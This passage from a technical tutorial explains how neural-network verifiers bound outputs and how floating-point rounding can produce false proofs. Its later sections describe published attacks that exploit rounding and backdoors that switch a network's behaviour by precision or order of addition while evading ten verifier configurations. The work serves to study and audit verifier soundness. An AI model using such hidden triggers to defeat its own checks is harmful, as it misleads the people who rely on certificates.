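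A verifier can run IBP first and compute linear bounds only for flagged cells. For the example network with a threshold of 0.75, this takes five IBP bounds and three linear ones. CLIPPER applies the same principle over time. By default, it encloses the states at each step in a box, and it carries linear functions across several steps only where the check fails.

The choice also depends on how the network was trained. A linear bound can improve only slightly on IBP when the network's tightness is 0.98, but IBP would need extremely small cells on an ordinarily trained network with a tightness of 0.001. Since k and q depend on the network, the cell size and the hardware, the most reliable way to choose is to run both methods on a few hundred cells and compare how long each takes to prove them, including any splits.

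## Checking that a reported bound can be trusted

The proof that IBP's lower bound never exceeds the true minimum assumes exact arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they normally round every result to the nearest number they can store. Rounding can push a computed bound above the true minimum, so a program can "prove" a false statement.

The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. The network 1 − ReLU(x) has minimum 1 − 2⁻²⁶ on the cell [0, 2⁻²⁶], and in exact arithmetic IBP returns exactly this number. The nearest 32-bit number is 1, since the next one below it is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so the program returns 1. If the threshold is 1, the program then accepts the false claim that the output is at least 1 on the whole cell.

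The error in this example is tiny, but rounding errors can be much larger when big numbers cancel. The sum −2²⁴ − 1 + 2²⁴ equals −1. In 32-bit arithmetic, −2²⁴ − 1 rounds to −2²⁴, and the sum comes out as 0. If a lower limit is the sum of these three terms, the computed limit is too high by 1.

### How large the rounding error can be

A neuron adds up n products wj·zj. As long as no result is too large or too close to zero for the format, each multiplication or addition has a relative error of at most u, which is 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) in 32-bit arithmetic. Each product goes through at most n roundings, one when the computer multiplies and up to n − 1 when it adds. Therefore

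|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · Σ|wj·zj|.

The factor in front is about n·u when n·u is small. For 128 products, it is about 0.06 in 16-bit arithmetic, 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit and 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ in 64-bit. Murray (2026) builds a verification method on this bound in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* and notes that the bound holds for any order of addition.

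The possible error is proportional to the sum of the products' absolute values, which can be far larger than the result. If the positive products add up to 500 and the negative ones to −499.99, the result is 0.01, but the error can be as large as 0.0076.

A proof has to cover the worst case, even though real rounding errors are usually much smaller than the worst-case bound because roundings up and down partly cancel. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the results of single operations differed between graphics processors. For transformers, the networks behind language models, the differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds.

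### Outward rounding

A verifier can avoid false proofs of this kind by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For 1 − ReLU(x) on the cell above, it then returns 1 − 2⁻²⁴, which is slightly below the true minimum. Each computed interval contains the exact one, so the proof by induction over the layers holds again. If the program stores centres and radii, it has to round each radius up and add to it a bound on the error in the centre.

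Outward rounding widens the intervals. The effect is negligible in 64-bit arithmetic but can be severe in 32-bit. Murray tested GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that accounts for rounding. On CIFAR-10, it certified 41.26% of the correctly classified test images with 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.02% with 32-bit. On MNIST, the share fell from 97.09% to 90.46%. These networks have eight to twelve hidden layers, and GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product, so the allowances build up quickly.

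Outward rounding takes extra time, because an ordinary processor has to keep switching between rounding down and rounding up. PyTorch, the library used by many verifiers that run on graphics processors, offers no control over the rounding direction. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *A domain-theoretic framework for robustness analysis of neural networks*, compute Lipschitz constants with outward rounding and as many digits as they need. They describe their method as validated but not scalable, and see its main use as a check on faster methods.

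### The network on paper and the network that runs

Outward rounding gives a valid bound for the network over the real numbers, but the network that actually runs is a different function because it rounds too. At x = 2⁻²⁶, a 32-bit version of 1 − ReLU(x) returns 1, so it satisfies the bound "the output is at least 1" even though the exact value, 1 − 2⁻²⁶, does not.

An interval that contains a neuron's exact value can still exclude the value the deployed program computes, because the program may add the terms in a different order. Suppose a neuron computes 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, which equals 2. Every step is exact in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic when the terms are added from left to right, so a verifier that uses this order with outward rounding returns [2, 2]. If the deployed program starts with 2²⁴ and then adds each 1, it loses both to rounding and returns 0.

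In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that this is a general problem. IBP with outward rounding bounds the exact sum whatever order it adds the terms in. It also bounds the deployed network's sum if IBP and the network use the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order can differ, there are always inputs for which the deployed network's result falls outside the interval. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) shows that interval analysis of the network's own floating-point operations gives bounds that contain every output of that network.

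The order of arithmetic operations is often unknown, because graphics processors split a sum among many threads and software libraries rearrange calculations to save time. According to Yao and colleagues, even repeated runs on the same processor can give slightly different outputs.

The error bound for a sum of n products avoids this problem because it holds for every order of addition. A verifier can compute a lower bound L on the network's exact output over the cell, then an upper bound E on the difference between the exact and deployed outputs at any point in the cell. The deployed output is then at least L − E. Murray does this with Lipschitz bounds instead of IBP, and also checks that no intermediate result is too large for the format. The method does not cover some ways of running a network, such as fast convolution algorithms that do not add up the products directly.

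For a reach-avoid supermartingale, only the controller runs on the real system. The certificate V is used only in the proof, so outward rounding is enough for V itself. If rounding changes the controller's action by at most δ, the next value of V changes by at most L_V·L_f·δ, where L_V and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of V and the system. With L_V = 5, L_f = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this bound is 0.00005. The verifier has to add it to the allowance τK, which was 0.02 in the earlier example with the same constants.

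### False proofs in current verifiers

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a workshop paper from July 2026, tests whether current verifiers return false proofs. Tsao and Talbot chose nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a VNN-COMP 2025 set of 100 problems, half of which have a violation. They gave each program five minutes per problem and switched off the searches for violations that many verifiers run first, so that the results depended only on the proof method. They also tested their own solver, JET, which uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding.

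| Verifier | False proofs | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| PyRAT, ordinary processor, outward rounding | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, either processor | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Marabou, ordinary processor | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| JET, either processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |

All the false proofs concern the same two small problems, for which other programs found violations. Tsao and Talbot blame rounding, but they did not rerun those proofs at higher precision, so a programming error is also possible. The settings matter too. In the competition itself, α,β-CROWN ran with a different solver and the search for violations switched on, and it solved the whole set without a wrong answer. Users who rely on α,β-CROWN should therefore leave that search on.

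The table also shows how slow outward rounding can be. PyRAT finished only one problem in time when it used outward rounding. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to the constant switching of rounding modes. JET runs on graphics processors with outward rounding, but it solved only two of the nine problems.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

An attacker can search for inputs where rounding changes the result. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that computes in floating point. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small pixel change would alter the image's classification. They then took the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification and added random changes of about 10⁻⁷ until rounding altered it. The attack worked in 82 of 320 cases (64 images,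 each tested with five ways of computing convolutions). For one fast convolution algorithm on CIFAR-10, it worked for 25 of 32 images.

An incomplete verifier's loose bounds give some protection against rounding errors. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still make it produce a false proof by choosing the network's weights themselves. In exact arithmetic, one neuron in their network could reach its activation threshold but never exceed it. CROWN merges consecutive layers when no ReLU between them can change sign, so it rounds differently from the deployed network, where rounding activated the neuron and changed the classification.

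Szász and colleagues hid a backdoor that depends on the computer rather than the input. They added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, and used its output to switch the network's behaviour. One such network classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other. Another network's behaviour depended on the order of addition. On a graphics processor with PyTorch, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in groups of ten.

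Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including one that uses IBP to compute its initial bounds. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of addition. None of the eight computing environments they tried triggered this last backdoor, but an allowed order would.

### When a safety margin is enough

People often argue that rounding errors are tiny enough for a small safety margin to cover them, and the evidence mostly supports this for ordinary networks. Murray used a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and that a proof assistant had checked. He searched for certified test images that the deployed 32-bit network would misclassify after a permitted change, and found none for three normally trained networks at their standard limits on the change. False certificates did exist, but only for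 changes of about 10⁻⁶ or less.

He then added a million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of the certified images, the search now found a misclassified image within the limit. When he made a similar change to a CIFAR-10 network, adding four million, the search found misclassified images for 370 of the certified images, or 7.9%.

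Therefore, no fixed margin can work for every network. The required margin depends on the sum of the absolute products, which a verifier can calculate. With 128 neurons whose outputs are near 1 and output weights near 0.1, the last layer's rounding error is at most about 0.0001. If the neurons' outputs are near a million, the error can be as large as 98. Murray's own method, which calculates the error, certifies nothing on the manipulated networks.

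The calculation also has to include the errors passed on from earlier layers. Suppose a network has two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs, one output and no biases, and the absolute values of each neuron's weights sum to at most 10. The sums of absolute products are then at most 10, 100 and 1,000 in the three layers, and the new rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are at most about 0.000001, 0.0008 and 0.0076. Each layer can also multiply the error it receives by up to 10, so the output error is at most about 0.015. With a threshold of 10, a lower bound of 10.02 for the network in exact arithmetic also proves the property for the deployed network, but a bound of 10.01 does not. If the deployed network uses 64-bit arithmetic, the output error is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

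IBP's gap often provides extra margin, but a user should not rely on it. The gap can be zero, as it is for 1 − ReLU(x), and training on IBP bounds makes it small by design.

### Auditing the cells

An auditor given a list of cells and bounds should first check that the cells cover the whole region, including its edges. A program that computes the cell edges by adding 0.1 ten times in 64-bit arithmetic ends at 0.9999999999999999, so the last cell stops short of the region's edge at 1. A safer program calculates each edge once, uses the same stored number for the cells on both sides, and sets the last edge to the region's limit.

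Comparing the total volume of the cells with the volume of the region can miss a gap, because overlapping cells elsewhere can make up for the missing volume. If the verifier split cells unevenly, the auditor can follow the splits from the original box and check that the parts of each split cell cover that cell. For a certificate's unsafe set, the list of cells must also include those that only partly overlap the set.

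### Auditing the comparison and the network

The program must compare the threshold with the lower bound when V has to stay above it, and with the upper bound when V has to stay below it. Running the program on a small problem with a known answer can reveal a mistake. For the example network on the unit square, it should return [0, 3] or a very slightly wider interval. It must not confirm that V stays above 1.2, because V is 1 at (0.5, 0).

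Some failed calculations return "not a number", a special value for which every comparison with a threshold is false. A program that flags a cell only if its bound is below the threshold would let this value pass, so it should instead accept a cell only if its bound is at least the threshold. Jia and Rinard cite a report that MIPVerify returned such values for networks from which the developers had removed some of the weights.

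The verifier must use the same weights as the deployed network. Converting weights from 32 to 64 bits does not change their values, but converting them to 16 bits can change each one by about 0.05%, so if the deployed network uses 16-bit weights, the verifier must use them too. The input scaling must also match. If the deployed program divides a distance in metres by 10 before passing it to the network, a check of the network on [0, 1] covers distances up to 10 metres. If the verifier also includes the division, the same box covers only the first metre. Running the deployed program and the verifier's version on the same raw inputs and comparing the outputs reveals most such mistakes.

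### Testing the bounds

The auditor should then evaluate the network at many points and check that no value is below the bound for its cell. One lower value disproves the bound. A difference of around 10⁻⁶ suggests rounding, while a difference of 0.1 more likely comes from a programming error or the wrong weights. This test is best run with the deployed program, on corners and points found by gradient descent as well as random points.

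This test is most useful on cells with a small gap. On the unit square, the correct bound for the example network is 0 and the true minimum is 1, so even a bound that is 0.9 too high would pass. On [0, 0.5] × [0.5, 1], the correct bound is 1.5, which V reaches at (0, 0.5), so the test would detect a bound only 0.01 too high.

Passing these tests does not prove the bounds correct. *SoundnessBench* (2024), the set of problems with planted violations, revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the set now includes a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. An auditor can run the verifier on these problems with the same settings used for the real problem.

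### Reporting undecided cells

The report must list every cell that the verifier did not decide, including those where it ran out of time or crashed. Tsao and Talbot stop splitting a box when its width reaches 10⁻⁶, and their algorithm returns "unknown" if any such box remains. Even one undecided cell leaves the property unproved for the whole region, but the user may still be able to restrict the system to the proved cells. To do that, they need each undecided cell's position, lower bound and lowest tested value.
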